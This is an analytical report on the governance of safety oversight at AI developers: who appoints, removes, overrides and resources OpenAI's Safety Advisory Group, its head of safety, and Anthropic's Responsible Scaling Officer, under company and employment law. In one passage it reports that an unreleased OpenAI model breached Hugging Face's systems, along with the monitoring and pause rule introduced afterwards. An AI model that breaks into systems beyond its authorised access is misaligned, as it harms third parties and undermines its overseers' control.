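# Who appoints and who can remove AI developers' safety oversight officers

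## Safety roles at AI developers and the powers held over them

Several of the companies that build the most capable AI models have published policies for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release or to continue training. They rely on a named officer, a group of senior staff, or a committee of the board to carry out these policies. These people are appointed, and in most cases they can be replaced. Who holds these powers matters most when a safety officer and management disagree, because an officer whom the chief executive can replace at any time is badly placed to refuse what the chief executive asks.

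### Safety frameworks and the people who apply them

A safety framework is a developer's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a fairly typical one. It covers only harms that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks three capabilities that could lead to harm on that scale: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI that speeds up AI research. It sets two thresholds for each. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it deploys a model that reaches "High". For a model that reaches "Critical", it also needs them during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. Staff test each new model and write up the results, and then someone has to judge whether it has crossed a threshold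 and whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI made its first "Critical" designation in September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the company had concluded its Astra model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and explains in it whether it thinks the benefits justify those risks. The chief executive and a designated officer approve the report and decide how it affects training and release.

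Anthropic calls its policy voluntary and has revised it eight times since the first version of September 2023. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was also working on a new version of its policy, the Preparedness Framework. A separate OpenAI document (OpenAI, 2026) matches the company's practices to legal requirements in California and the European Union, but still describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

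At both companies, the decision depends a good deal on who makes it, because it requires judgment. Under OpenAI's framework, staff combine test scores with "holistic judgment", and Anthropic lists judgment calls about the policy's meaning among its officer's duties.

Three kinds of role supply that judgment. A safety officer is one person in a named post, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who approves training and release decisions together with the chief executive. An advisory group consists of staff who review the evidence and make recommendations. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG), for example, sends its recommendations to the chief executive or a delegate, who may reject them. A board committee consists of company directors, and the best-known example is OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC). These roles differ more in rank than in expertise. Safety officers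 and advisory-group members are normally employees who report directly or indirectly to the chief executive, while directors rank above the chief executive.

### Five powers that are easy to confuse

At least five separate powers affect a safety officer's independence, and a company can give each of them to a different person.

The first power over a safety role is the power to create or abolish it. Anthropic commits in its policy to keeping the position of Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), but a company can amend its own policy. Under Anthropic's procedure, the chief executive and the RSO propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the company's trust. When a role exists only in a safety framework, the power to amend the framework includes the power to abolish the role.

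The appointing authority is whoever has the power to choose the safety officer. This power affects oversight long before any dispute. A chief executive who picks a like-minded officer may never need to overrule them, and no outsider could point to a moment when anything went wrong.

Removal power is the right to end an officer's tenure in the post, whether or not they stay employed. A company can use it by dismissing the officer, moving them to another job at the same salary, or merging the post into a bigger one. If the post has a fixed term, the appointing authority can also wait for the term to end and name somebody else, so a short renewable term may protect the officer less than it appears to.

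Control over resources is another power held over safety officers, who need staff, computing time for tests, and access to the model early enough to test it properly. OpenAI's framework makes the chief executive or a delegate responsible for resourcing the work. Anthropic makes its RSO responsible for overseeing whether the work gets sufficient resources, which is useful but not the same as controlling the budget. Control over the officer's own pay is a similar power.

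An override is a decision to proceed against the refusal or recommendation of someone in a safety role, without removing that person from the post. Overriding an advisory group takes no special procedure, because the person with the final decision can simply decide against its advice.

Protection against one of these powers does very little against the others. Suppose two developers each have one safety officer. At the first, no model ships without the officer's signature, and nobody else can sign, not even the chief executive. But the company has no rule about the officer's tenure, so the chief executive can get a model released without overriding the officer, by moving the officer to a research job and having a deputy take over and sign. At the second developer, the officer serves a five-year term, which only the board can cut short, and only for misconduct. The officer's opinion is only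 advice, though, so the chief executive can release a model despite the officer's objection without removing the officer.

It isn't obvious which officer is better off or which company is safer. The second officer stays in the job and can still warn the board and object again next time. But to get past the first officer's veto, the chief executive must at least remove the officer, which colleagues will notice and may resent, whereas ignoring a memo attracts little attention. Much depends on whether anyone with power over the chief executive learns what happened.

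### What the law supplies by default

Where a safety framework doesn't assign one of these powers, company law and employment law determine who holds it. Delaware's company law matters most here because so many large American companies incorporate there. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October ahead of a planned share sale, lists the company's state of incorporation as Delaware and its headquarters as San Francisco.

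Under section 141 of the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, a corporation's business is managed "by or under the direction of" its board. The holders of a majority of the voting shares can remove directors with or without cause, but they normally need cause if the directors serve staggered terms. If one class of shares has the right to elect particular directors, the vote of that class decides whether to remove them without cause. This kind of arrangement lets Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) choose directors such as Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis. The board can also set up committees of its own members and give them all its authority except over bylaw changes and a few matters that require a shareholder vote. A safety committee can therefore have the power to stop a release if the board or the bylaws grant it.

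Under Section 142, the bylaws or the board determine how a company chooses its officers and how long they serve. An officer stays until a successor takes over or until "earlier resignation or removal", but the section contains no rule on who can remove an officer. It also leaves titles to the bylaws and board resolutions, so a "safety officer" under a safety framework may not be an officer in the corporate sense. Anthropic, for instance, describes its RSO as a designated member of staff.

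These sections have no rule on hiring or firing staff who aren't corporate officers. Boards usually leave such matters to the chief executive, but only by custom and delegation. A board could adopt a bylaw requiring its approval for the choice of safety officer or its consent to a dismissal. Delaware also lets a company go further and use its certificate of incorporation (its founding charter) to give some of the board's powers to other people. Delaware law therefore allows a developer to protect a safety officer but doesn't require it to.

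Employment law offers the officer little more protection. In every state except Montana, employment is usually at will, meaning that an employer may dismiss an employee at any time for any reason the law does not forbid, according to the US government's *Termination guidance for employers* (2025). California's statute, reproduced in Justia's *CA Labor Code § 2922* (2024), applies this rule to any job without a specified term. At-will employers can also cut pay and benefits without notice, according to an undated overview from the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL). A contract can override the rule, for example by allowing dismissal only for cause, but US companies typically negotiate individual contracts only with high-level employees. A safety officer who is also a senior executive may therefore have one, but an engineer on an advisory group probably doesn't. Most other countries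 require cause for dismissal, so a developer's staff abroad may have stronger protection.

The forbidden reasons for firing an employee include retaliation for reporting illegal or unsafe workplace practices and punishment for refusing to break the law. These protections are a poor fit for a safety officer who blocks a release, because the officer's complaint will usually be that a model's safeguards fall short of the company's own voluntary policy, which is not in itself illegal. AI statutes can change this where they attach legal duties to a published framework. The officer might instead argue that the company's written promises form an implied contract. Anthropic promises in its policy to protect people who report noncompliance from retaliation, and courts in 41 states and the District of Columbia recognize implied contracts of employment, by NCSL's count. However, such claims are hard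 to prove, and employers can guard against them with a plain disclaimer.

Public benefit corporations come up constantly in this field. Under Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, a public benefit corporation is a for-profit company that names at least one public benefit in its certificate of incorporation. Its directors must balance that benefit against the shareholders' financial interests and the interests of the people whom the company's conduct materially affects.

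Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a form that gives the board discretion rather than protecting the safety officer. Directors satisfy the balancing duty if their decision is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026) reports that the court first ruled on the duties of public benefit corporation directors in July 2026, applying that lenient test and dismissing the shareholders' claims. The case concerned a financing round, so applying it to AI safety requires inference. But the same test would seem to protect a board whether it gave up revenue to back its safety officer or listened to the officer and released the model anyway.

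The officer and members of the public also cannot go to court to enforce the balance. Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue. If the company is listed on a national exchange, they need either 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. For a company of Anthropic's size, a listing would greatly reduce the holding required.

### The release dispute

One hypothetical case, which this report calls the release dispute, is enough to test any of these arrangements. A developer has finished a model, and the chief executive wants to release it this month, perhaps because a competitor is about to release its own. The safety officer or advisory group has read the test results and thinks the safeguards are inadequate. The evidence is ambiguous, and both sides are sincere.

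Most real disagreements are presumably milder. For example, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) can recommend extra safeguards or a more limited deployment, and a chief executive will often accept such a recommendation. But formal powers matter little when everyone is willing to compromise, so the harder disagreements are still the ones to examine.

The outcome of the dispute would depend on who decides whether the model is released, who can replace the objector, who can block that replacement, and who would learn of it.

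A Delaware company's safety framework might create the post of safety officer without saying who decides on releases or how long the officer serves. In that case, the chief executive decides on a release, using authority that the board has delegated and could take back. If the officer is an ordinary employee, the chief executive can also replace the officer. A majority of the board could stop the replacement, and whoever elects the directors could eventually change the board. The officer might have grounds to sue, but the dispute over the release would almost certainly end before the lawsuit did.

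All of this assumes that the directors know the safety officer has been replaced. Sections 141 and 142 do not require a chief executive to tell them about staff changes below the level of corporate officer. Section 141 also protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees. The directors could therefore receive a report from a new safety officer approving the release and have no particular reason to ask what happened to the previous one.

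## OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and the chief executive

Under Appendix B of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the chief executive, Sam Altman, can choose every member of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and can reject its advice.

### Who fills the seats

Under version 2 of the framework, dated April 2025, "OpenAI Leadership" appoints the members and chair of the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI defines Leadership as the chief executive "or a person designated by them". Sam Altman, the chief executive, could therefore delegate the choice, and the framework doesn't restrict whom he may designate or require OpenAI to announce it. Members "serve for one year terms", and Leadership may reappoint them. The chair's role is "expected to rotate", but the framework sets no interval.

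The chief executive doesn't have to consult anyone about appointments to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). The framework doesn't fix the group's size or reserve a seat for anyone, even the head of safety. It describes the members as OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the post that announced version 2, calls them "internal safety leaders", which is narrower. The framework's wording would allow a chief executive to add a few product executives who are eager to release models.

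Appendix B has no rule on removing a member before their one-year term ends. It doesn't limit removal to misconduct or any other cause, so the term doesn't clearly guarantee a full year in the seat. Members are also employees, whom OpenAI can usually move or dismiss at will. Since the SAG is an internal group, a member who leaves the company presumably leaves the SAG too.

### What changed after 2023

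The first version of the framework, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, dates from December 2023. According to *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*, a summary from the time, the chief executive appointed the SAG's members for year-long terms. The summary was broadly right but omitted a role for the board of directors.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing authority | Chief executive or designee | Chief executive or designee |
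| Consultation | "in consultation with the BoD" | None required |
| Term | Membership "will rotate yearly" | "one year terms" |
| Reappointment | Allowed | Allowed |
| Removal during the term | No rule | No rule |
| Information for directors | Documentation "without needing to proactively ask", plus a right to require reports | "visibility into processes", plus a right to require reports |

Consultation would not have let the directors block an appointment. But the seats came up every year, so the directors would have had a yearly occasion to ask why someone was no longer on the list. Version 2 omits the consultation sentence, which removes that occasion. The last of the twelve key changes in its change log is to "clarify the governance process", but neither the log nor the announcement mentions the consultation. OpenAI may still consult the board in practice. In 2023 it called this "common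 for important roles in general", and whoever drafted version 2 may have thought the sentence unnecessary.

The change in what directors receive probably matters more. The 2023 rules required the Preparedness team, which tested the models, to send a monthly report to the board and management. They also required the SAG's chair to share each case with the board when forwarding it to Leadership. Version 2 contains neither requirement. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can still demand reports, but its members must know there is something to ask about.

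OpenAI was still relying on Appendix B in May 2026. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's legal obligations, refers readers there for details of how it governs deployments. The planned rewrite of the Preparedness Framework could change these rules, but *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the August post in which OpenAI promised the rewrite, discusses monitoring, alignment and security at length and doesn't mention the SAG. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) said most of the existing framework dates back to 2023, which is true of the rules on the SAG's membership.

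Under version 2, Leadership decides on any proposed change to the framework after the SAG reviews it and makes a recommendation. The chief executive therefore also controls the rules for appointing the SAG, unless the board steps in.

### From test results to a decision

The first step is to determine whether the framework covers a model. If this is unclear, the SAG makes the final decision, one of the few it makes by itself. Staff then run automated tests on the model, for which OpenAI has set indicative pass marks in advance, and compile the results in a Capabilities Report.

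The SAG reads this report and decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can first ask for a "deep dive", which might involve experts who try to get dangerous help out of the model, or a laboratory study by an outside organization.

If the model has crossed a threshold, the SAG also needs a Safeguards Report, in which staff explain how the model could cause severe harm in the planned deployment, which safeguards address each route to that harm, how well they work, and how much risk remains. The SAG may seek an independent expert's opinion. It can then recommend deployment, request more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stronger ones or a more limited deployment.

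That list does not include an outright "no", although a recommendation to wait for safeguards that don't exist yet would come close. The SAG must also "strive" to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while reducing the risk. The 2023 version had a similar line but also said that pausing deployment or development might be necessary as a last resort.

The Safety Advisory Group sends its recommendation to OpenAI Leadership, which makes "all final decisions, including accepting any residual risks". The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board may reverse them.

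OpenAI's framework doesn't settle whether the company could release a model and still be compliant if the SAG had found the model's safeguards insufficient. A "High" model's safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk before deployment, and the SAG is responsible for assessing whether they do. But Appendix B gives the chief executive the last word, so if the chief executive judged the safeguards sufficient, OpenAI would presumably treat a release as compliant. A critic could reply that the company had broken its central commitment, since the body responsible for the assessment had reached the opposite conclusion. Any employee may report a possible violation, but OpenAI itself would investigate the report.

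### Emergencies and disagreements within the group

Version 2 provides a fast track for rare cases in which a severe risk develops quickly, for instance because staff have learned something new about a model's safety. The SAG then handles the report urgently, and its chair "should also coordinate with OpenAI Leadership for immediate reaction". This doesn't let the chair halt work alone. In 2023, the Preparedness team had the right to request the fast track, but version 2 gives that right to "we" without specifying who that is.

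The 2023 version includes a worked example of the fast track. The Preparedness team discovers a much more effective way of prompting models and forecasts that a model still in training will reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity within six months. The SAG accepts the forecast, the chief executive agrees, and the board does not overrule the decision, so OpenAI holds off on further training until it has adequate safeguards. The chief executive also agrees with the SAG in a second example, about a model that is too good at persuasion, so neither example shows how OpenAI would handle a serious dispute between them.

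In August 2026, after one of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI gave staff a quicker way to stop some work. A new monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. But this rule deals with dangerous behavior by a model that is already running, so it wouldn't help a SAG member who objects to a release.

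When SAG members disagree with each other, the chair "makes any final decisions needed for the SAG", so the SAG can make a favorable recommendation even if every member except the chair objects. The framework doesn't provide for a vote, a quorum or a written dissent. OpenAI commits to documenting the SAG's decision and reasoning, but the record need not include the views of members the chair overruled.

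A chief executive who wants different advice therefore only has to replace the chair. Appendix B does not rule out doing this in the middle of a case.

### The heads of safety and preparedness

The SAG shares oversight of the framework with "the safety organization leader", the nearest thing in Appendix B to a safety officer. The appendix doesn't cover how OpenAI hires this person, how long they serve or who can remove them, so management decides all three unless the board steps in.

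That leader is presumably Saachi Jain. In *OpenAI preparedness team*, Constantin (2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson who called Jain "our head of safety" and said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Jain. OpenAI said this in August 2026 while disputing a Financial Times report that it had disbanded the Preparedness team. Constantin points out that OpenAI had not previously named the executive in charge of this work.

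The quoted statement leaves out whom Jain reports to. Every reporting line at OpenAI ends with the chief executive, but the managers in between make some difference. If Jain reports to Altman, an objection from the head of safety goes directly to the person who decides. If Jain reports to a research executive who has models to ship, that executive could soften or withhold the objection, and might also decide whether Jain stays.

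The head of preparedness's place in this structure is less clear. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in December 2025 that OpenAI was looking for one and that Altman had called the job "a critical role at an important time". Altman's interest suggests that the chief executive would have a say in the hire, although the framework doesn't require it. In May 2026, OpenAI's document on its legal obligations listed the head of preparedness and the head of safety systems separately among the people who may propose changes to that document. The spokesperson's August statement didn't mention a head of preparedness, which leaves unclear whether the post still existed and, if it did, whether its holder reported to Jain.

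Replacing a head of safety would be much more visible than removing a SAG member, and would probably force OpenAI to give some explanation. A head of safety has a full-time job with no fixed end, manages people, and probably has a lot of influence over the evidence that the SAG sees. SAG members serve for one year alongside another job, so they could lose their seats without losing pay, and few outsiders would notice.

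If someone holds both a safety post and a seat on the SAG, the chief executive can take away the seat and leave them in the post. They would still run the safety teams but no longer help write the SAG's recommendation.

### The release dispute at OpenAI

Suppose the Safety Advisory Group recommends that OpenAI first release a model with "High" cyberattack capabilities only to vetted security firms. The chief executive can reject this recommendation the same day and release the model to everyone.

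The SAG also couldn't hold up the release by asking for another round of tests, which could take weeks. Both versions of the framework allow Leadership to decide without the SAG's participation, so that the SAG "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The chief executive can therefore override the SAG's advice or go ahead before the SAG has given any.

An objection from the head of safety would have more influence inside the company but no more formal authority, because the framework doesn't require that person to sign off on a release.

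The chief executive can override the SAG without removing any of its members, and what happens next depends on who finds out. Employees have a good chance of finding out because they may request a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, unless the information is highly sensitive. If they discuss it with each other, the whole company could know within days. The public would learn less, because OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments but not the SAG's recommendation, and it may redact what it publishes.

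Only the directors could reverse the decision, and under version 2 nobody has to tell them that the SAG objected. They can require reports, but under the framework those reports come from Leadership, which rejected the advice. Under the 2023 rules, the SAG's chair would have sent them the case directly. A conscientious chief executive would tell the directors anyway, and a SAG chair who felt strongly could presumably approach them uninvited, though this would take some courage because the chair is an employee whose seat is up for renewal within the year.

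### How much the one-year term matters

The one-year term may be the weak point in this arrangement. If a member raises objections, the chief executive could appoint somebody else when the term ends, and OpenAI could truthfully say that the term had ended. The framework doesn't name the members or require OpenAI to announce changes, so outsiders would struggle to tell a punishment from an ordinary rotation. Some members may object less often because they know this.

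The rules allow all of this, but the chief executive would gain little from replacing SAG members in any single dispute, since overruling them is easier. The gain comes over several releases, because repeatedly overruling the SAG creates a record that directors, regulators and courts might one day read. In its document on legal obligations, OpenAI also undertakes to record why it considers a model's risks acceptable, "as informed by recommendations" from the SAG, and that explanation looks much better if the SAG agreed. The chief executive could get agreement by changing the membership, without giving the remaining members any instructions.

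The one-year term is only partly to blame. Without it, members would probably serve for as long as the chief executive liked, which is hardly safer. But the chief executive can drop a member by letting the term expire, whereas dropping someone with an open-ended seat requires a decision to remove them, and people may ask why.

OpenAI defends the arrangement by saying it brings "fresh and timely perspectives" while allowing some continuity. New members can help, because people who have approved five models in a row may find it awkward to conclude that the sixth, built in much the same way, is unsafe. But OpenAI could bring in new members without letting the chief executive choose who stays. A single three-year term with no reappointment would do so just as reliably, and members would have no renewal to worry about. The drawback is that few people inside a company understand both biological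 weapons and language models, and OpenAI might not want to lose them from the SAG for good. In that case, the board could decide on renewals instead of the chief executive.

A better defense is that advisers need the confidence of the person they advise. A chief executive who thinks the SAG is obstructive or incompetent will stop listening to it, and since the SAG can't block anything, it will then have no influence. Members whom the chief executive chose and trusts may get more safeguards adopted through persuasion than a hostile group the chief executive can't remove. This is a good reason to let a chief executive pick private advisers.

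The SSC also needs the SAG's assessments to oversee management, and OpenAI cites the SAG when it explains its safety practices to the public. In an update on its voluntary commitments, for example, OpenAI (2025) said that it had set up the SAG "to provide structured oversight and decision making". Directors who rely on the assessments have good reason to care whether the chief executive picked the assessors because they were agreeable. The 2023 consultation rule was a modest response to that problem. The chief executive still made the choice, but the directors had a chance to notice who had left.

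## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) and chief executive, Dario Amodei, must both approve training and release decisions, whereas OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only advise. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no rules on who appoints the RSO, how long they serve, or who can remove them and on what grounds.

Such rules may exist elsewhere, perhaps in a bylaw, a board resolution, or the separate compliance frameworks Anthropic uses for legal requirements such as California's SB 53. If they don't, the chief executive can probably reassign the RSO like any other employee.

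### The RSO's duties

Version 3.4 of the policy took effect in July 2026 and was still current on the web page that Anthropic (2026) updated on December 2. It makes the RSO responsible for implementing the policy. The RSO's duties include proposing changes to the policy, approving "relevant model development or deployment decisions", reviewing major contracts, overseeing the policy's implementation and the resources for it, handling reports of noncompliance, and making judgment calls about what the policy means.

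The RSO reviews contracts for consistency with the policy, which lets the RSO step in early. For example, a partnership might oblige Anthropic to give a large customer its next model by a certain date, and blocking the release would then be far harder than objecting to the contract before it was signed. It is unclear whether the RSO can stop Anthropic from signing such a contract.

The officer's most important duty may be interpreting the policy. For example, some of Anthropic's firmest commitments apply only to "highly capable" models, those that cross its threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic considers this threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model or is about to have one, and clearly leads its competitors, it must delay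 development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

In November 2026, it became unclear whether Anthropic had reached that threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes an amended prospectus in which the company said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models". A day earlier, Anthropic had published its assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet it, though it called this assessment uncertain. Zinner thinks both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of Anthropic's research. Which commitments now apply is still a judgment call, and the policy makes such calls part of the RSO's job.

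Outsiders may judge differently than Anthropic does. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, had access to non-public data when it examined part of Anthropic's August report on its models' risks. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

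The RSO can sometimes make an outside review compulsory. Anthropic must obtain one when a report covers highly capable models and its public version omits information that matters for judging the risk. The RSO, the chief executive, the board and the company's trust can each determine that the public version omits such information, but the trust must approve the choice of reviewer.

### Two approvals and no tie-break

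Anthropic calls these periodic assessments Risk Reports. Its experts draft them, colleagues look for weaknesses, and trusted outsiders usually comment. Each draft and the feedback on it then go to the chief executive and the RSO, who "make the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any development or deployment plans that depend on it.

The policy has no procedure for a disagreement between the chief executive and the RSO. It seems to require both approvals for a Risk Report, so either person can hold it up. Requiring the RSO's approval would have little point if the chief executive could override it. Someone eager to release the model could reply that the two have to reach some decision and that the more senior one should break the tie. But the RSO has the duty to interpret the policy and could reject that argument, at least while still in the post.

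In a 2024 LessWrong discussion, *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, one critic complained that an earlier version of this procedure, in version 2.0 of the policy, made safeguards depend on "the personal judgment of Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan", and that a chief executive has a huge incentive to release models. Kaplan had just become RSO. Another participant replied that Amodei had gained no power to declare a model safe, only a veto after staff had concluded that it was. The critic withdrew part of the complaint but still thought the policy relied too much on an opaque internal process.

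The reply is persuasive when the staff agree with each other. If they don't, version 3.4 lets the chief executive and RSO approve a plan that some of the report's drafters oppose. The second approval is then useful only if the RSO is willing to disagree with Amodei.

A developer can argue that its model adds little danger because other companies' models already pose similar risks. Anthropic calls this a marginal risk analysis. If this analysis plays "a major role" in Anthropic's decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which elects most of the directors, must also explicitly approve the Risk Report. This extra check seems sensible, because every developer can make the same argument at once while the total risk keeps growing.

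Whether the comparison plays a major role is also open to interpretation, so an RSO who disagrees with the chief executive could use that question to involve the directors and trustees. The directors and trustees probably have to approve the report in addition to the two executives, since Anthropic requires their approval "rather than just" the executives'. But a board that wanted to proceed might read those words as letting it approve the report without the RSO.

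In ordinary cases, the chief executive and RSO approve a Risk Report and must then promptly share it with the directors and trustees, along with their decisions and the internal feedback. Under version 2.0 of the policy, they had to share a decision to deploy "before moving forward", which gave the directors some chance to intervene.

Another, less obvious gap is that the duty to share begins with approval, so a refusal by the RSO doesn't trigger it. Anthropic separately promises to brief the LTBT regularly on developments related to its Risk Reports. A refusal would arguably belong in such a briefing, but the two executives might well spend weeks trying to settle the matter first.

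### How the post has changed since version 1.0

Anthropic promised to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer in the first version of its policy, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI. In version 2.2, Anthropic committed to maintaining the position, and that commitment remains, though the work around the position has changed more.

| Version | Change affecting the RSO |
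|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Anthropic commits to appointing an RSO |
| 2.0, October 2024 | The RSO's duties expand |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Anthropic rewrites the policy around Risk Reports |
| 3.2, April 2026 | The LTBT gains regular briefings, the right to request outside reviews, and approval over the choice of reviewers |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Fully unredacted Risk Reports go to at least 200 employees, no longer to all staff with regular clearance |

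Version 3.0 probably reduced the RSO's leverage, though it kept the post. Anthropic had previously committed not to train or deploy models without safeguards that kept risks below acceptable levels. An RSO who found the safeguards inadequate could say that the policy ruled out the release. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it says that it can't commit to following those recommendations if other developers don't. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

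Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace. That may be correct, but it also gives a chief executive a ready answer to an RSO who wants to wait. The RSO now often has to argue that a model's risks outweigh its benefits, which is harder than citing a rule.

### From McCandlish to Kaplan

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the chief technology officer, oversaw the policy's first year as RSO. Jared Kaplan, another co-founder and the chief science officer, took over in October 2024. Anthropic announced the change near the end of *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), a post mostly about version 2.0 of the policy. The post didn't say who had chosen Kaplan or how long the appointment would last. It did say that McCandlish would continue to focus on work as chief technology officer.

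Kaplan is presumably still the RSO. But version 3.4 doesn't name the holder, and it contains no promise to announce a change.

Nothing suggests that the handover followed a dispute. Anthropic's review of the first year found only small lapses, such as a round of tests that staff finished three days late. McCandlish had another demanding job, which is a good reason to give up the post. But a chief executive who wanted to remove a difficult RSO could announce it in almost the same words.

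In the same post, Anthropic advertised for a Head of Responsible Scaling to coordinate the teams that carry out the policy. Someone easier to replace than a co-founder may therefore do much of the daily work. That person could find a serious problem and still have to persuade Kaplan to act on it.

### A founder's standing

Kaplan's standing may protect the RSO better than a rule would. If Amodei took the post away because Kaplan had blocked a release, Kaplan would still be chief science officer and could tell the directors why. As a co-founder, Kaplan is also due to join the company through which the founders will control 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters after Anthropic's planned listing. Amodei would have to keep working with Kaplan, so he has good reason to take Kaplan's objections seriously. An ordinary employee would have much less influence, even with a five-year term and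 protection against dismissal.

The objection is that a founder with equity and executive duties is part of management. Kaplan presumably owns a valuable stake in Anthropic, and delaying a release could reduce the value of that stake while the company prepares to go public. A chief science officer has also probably helped plan the research behind the model, and may find it hard to conclude that the model is too dangerous to release.

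Anthropic recognizes this kind of conflict in its rules for outside reviewers of Risk Reports, which bar both the reviewing organization and the people conducting the review from having a financial interest in the company. A founder with shares would fail that test, as would most employees with shares. However, an RSO with no stake in the company and no other senior job might struggle to get anyone's attention.

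Kaplan's position makes it safer to object, but Kaplan's shares and executive job may reduce the inclination to do so. A rule against dismissal wouldn't make Kaplan more willing to object, because it would only stop the company from punishing an RSO who had already decided to. Kaplan's standing probably provides enough of that protection already.

The case for rules is stronger once someone other than Kaplan might become RSO. The next RSO won't inherit his standing, and could be a capable employee with no founder's shares and no close relationship with the directors. Anthropic could require the board's consent to remove an RSO with little difficulty while a founder holds the post. Introducing such a rule after a dispute had begun would be harder, because the chief executive and the RSO are supposed to propose amendments together.

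### Reporting violations of the policy

The RSO also receives reports that Anthropic may have broken its policy. Employees can submit them anonymously, and they can bypass the RSO by going to at least one executive who doesn't report to the RSO. If a report concerns the RSO's conduct, at least one director must receive it.

Anthropic has published a separate policy on reporting and retaliation. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, notes that the policy covers only suspected noncompliance with the Responsible Scaling Policy. At the time of AIWI's analysis, Anthropic had not published its policies on other violations of law and misconduct. Employees, directors, research partners and organizations that test models all seem to be able to use the reporting channels. Anthropic (2026) posted an update in March that added channels and gave employees a way to ask informally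 whether something might be a violation.

Anthropic promises to investigate each report promptly and correct any violation it confirms. The board receives quarterly updates on all reports, including those Anthropic couldn't substantiate. It learns of a report sooner only if the report is substantiated and involves a material safety risk. A report about a release could therefore take up to three months to reach the board if investigators dismissed it or were still working on it.

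The promise to protect people who report violations from retaliation would probably do little to protect an RSO who refused to approve a release, because the RSO would be carrying out a duty rather than reporting a violation. If the chief executive then appointed a new RSO who approved the release, Anthropic could say that it had followed the procedure.

The former RSO could still report being replaced as an attempt to evade the policy, and any later punishment might count as retaliation. But protection against retaliation for the report wouldn't necessarily give them back the post.

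The RSO would have a much better case if Amodei released the model without any RSO's approval. That looks like a violation, and dismissing the RSO for reporting it would look like retaliation. However, version 3.4 guarantees that a director receives complaints about the RSO but makes no such guarantee for complaints about the chief executive. The separate reporting policy may fill this gap. If it doesn't, the RSO's complaint could go to an executive whose job depends on Amodei.

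Anthropic also protects an RSO who leaves by promising not to use non-disparagement terms to stop former employees from publicly raising safety concerns. A former RSO may still have to keep technical details confidential but could say that they had opposed a release, and a chief executive would have to consider that before forcing them out.

### When the RSO refuses

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, announced on November 30, 2026, that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A chief executive doesn't need the RSO's agreement to hold back a release, so the pause is weak evidence of what would happen if Kaplan wanted to wait and Amodei didn't.

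In that dispute, Amodei might first argue that Kaplan's approval wasn't needed yet. Anthropic doesn't publish a Risk Report with every model, so a new model could be ready when no report was awaiting approval. If the model was significantly more capable than its predecessors, Anthropic would have to publish a risk analysis, but the two-approval procedure is written for Risk Reports. Kaplan would have to rely on the RSO's general duty to approve "relevant" deployment decisions. Amodei could hardly deny that this duty covers the release of a major new model.

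If Amodei accepted this but released the model anyway, the breach would be fairly easy to identify. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of its compliance with the policy's main procedures, and the reviewers should notice a missing approval, though probably months after the release. Kaplan could alert the directors at once, and they could order Amodei to withdraw the model.

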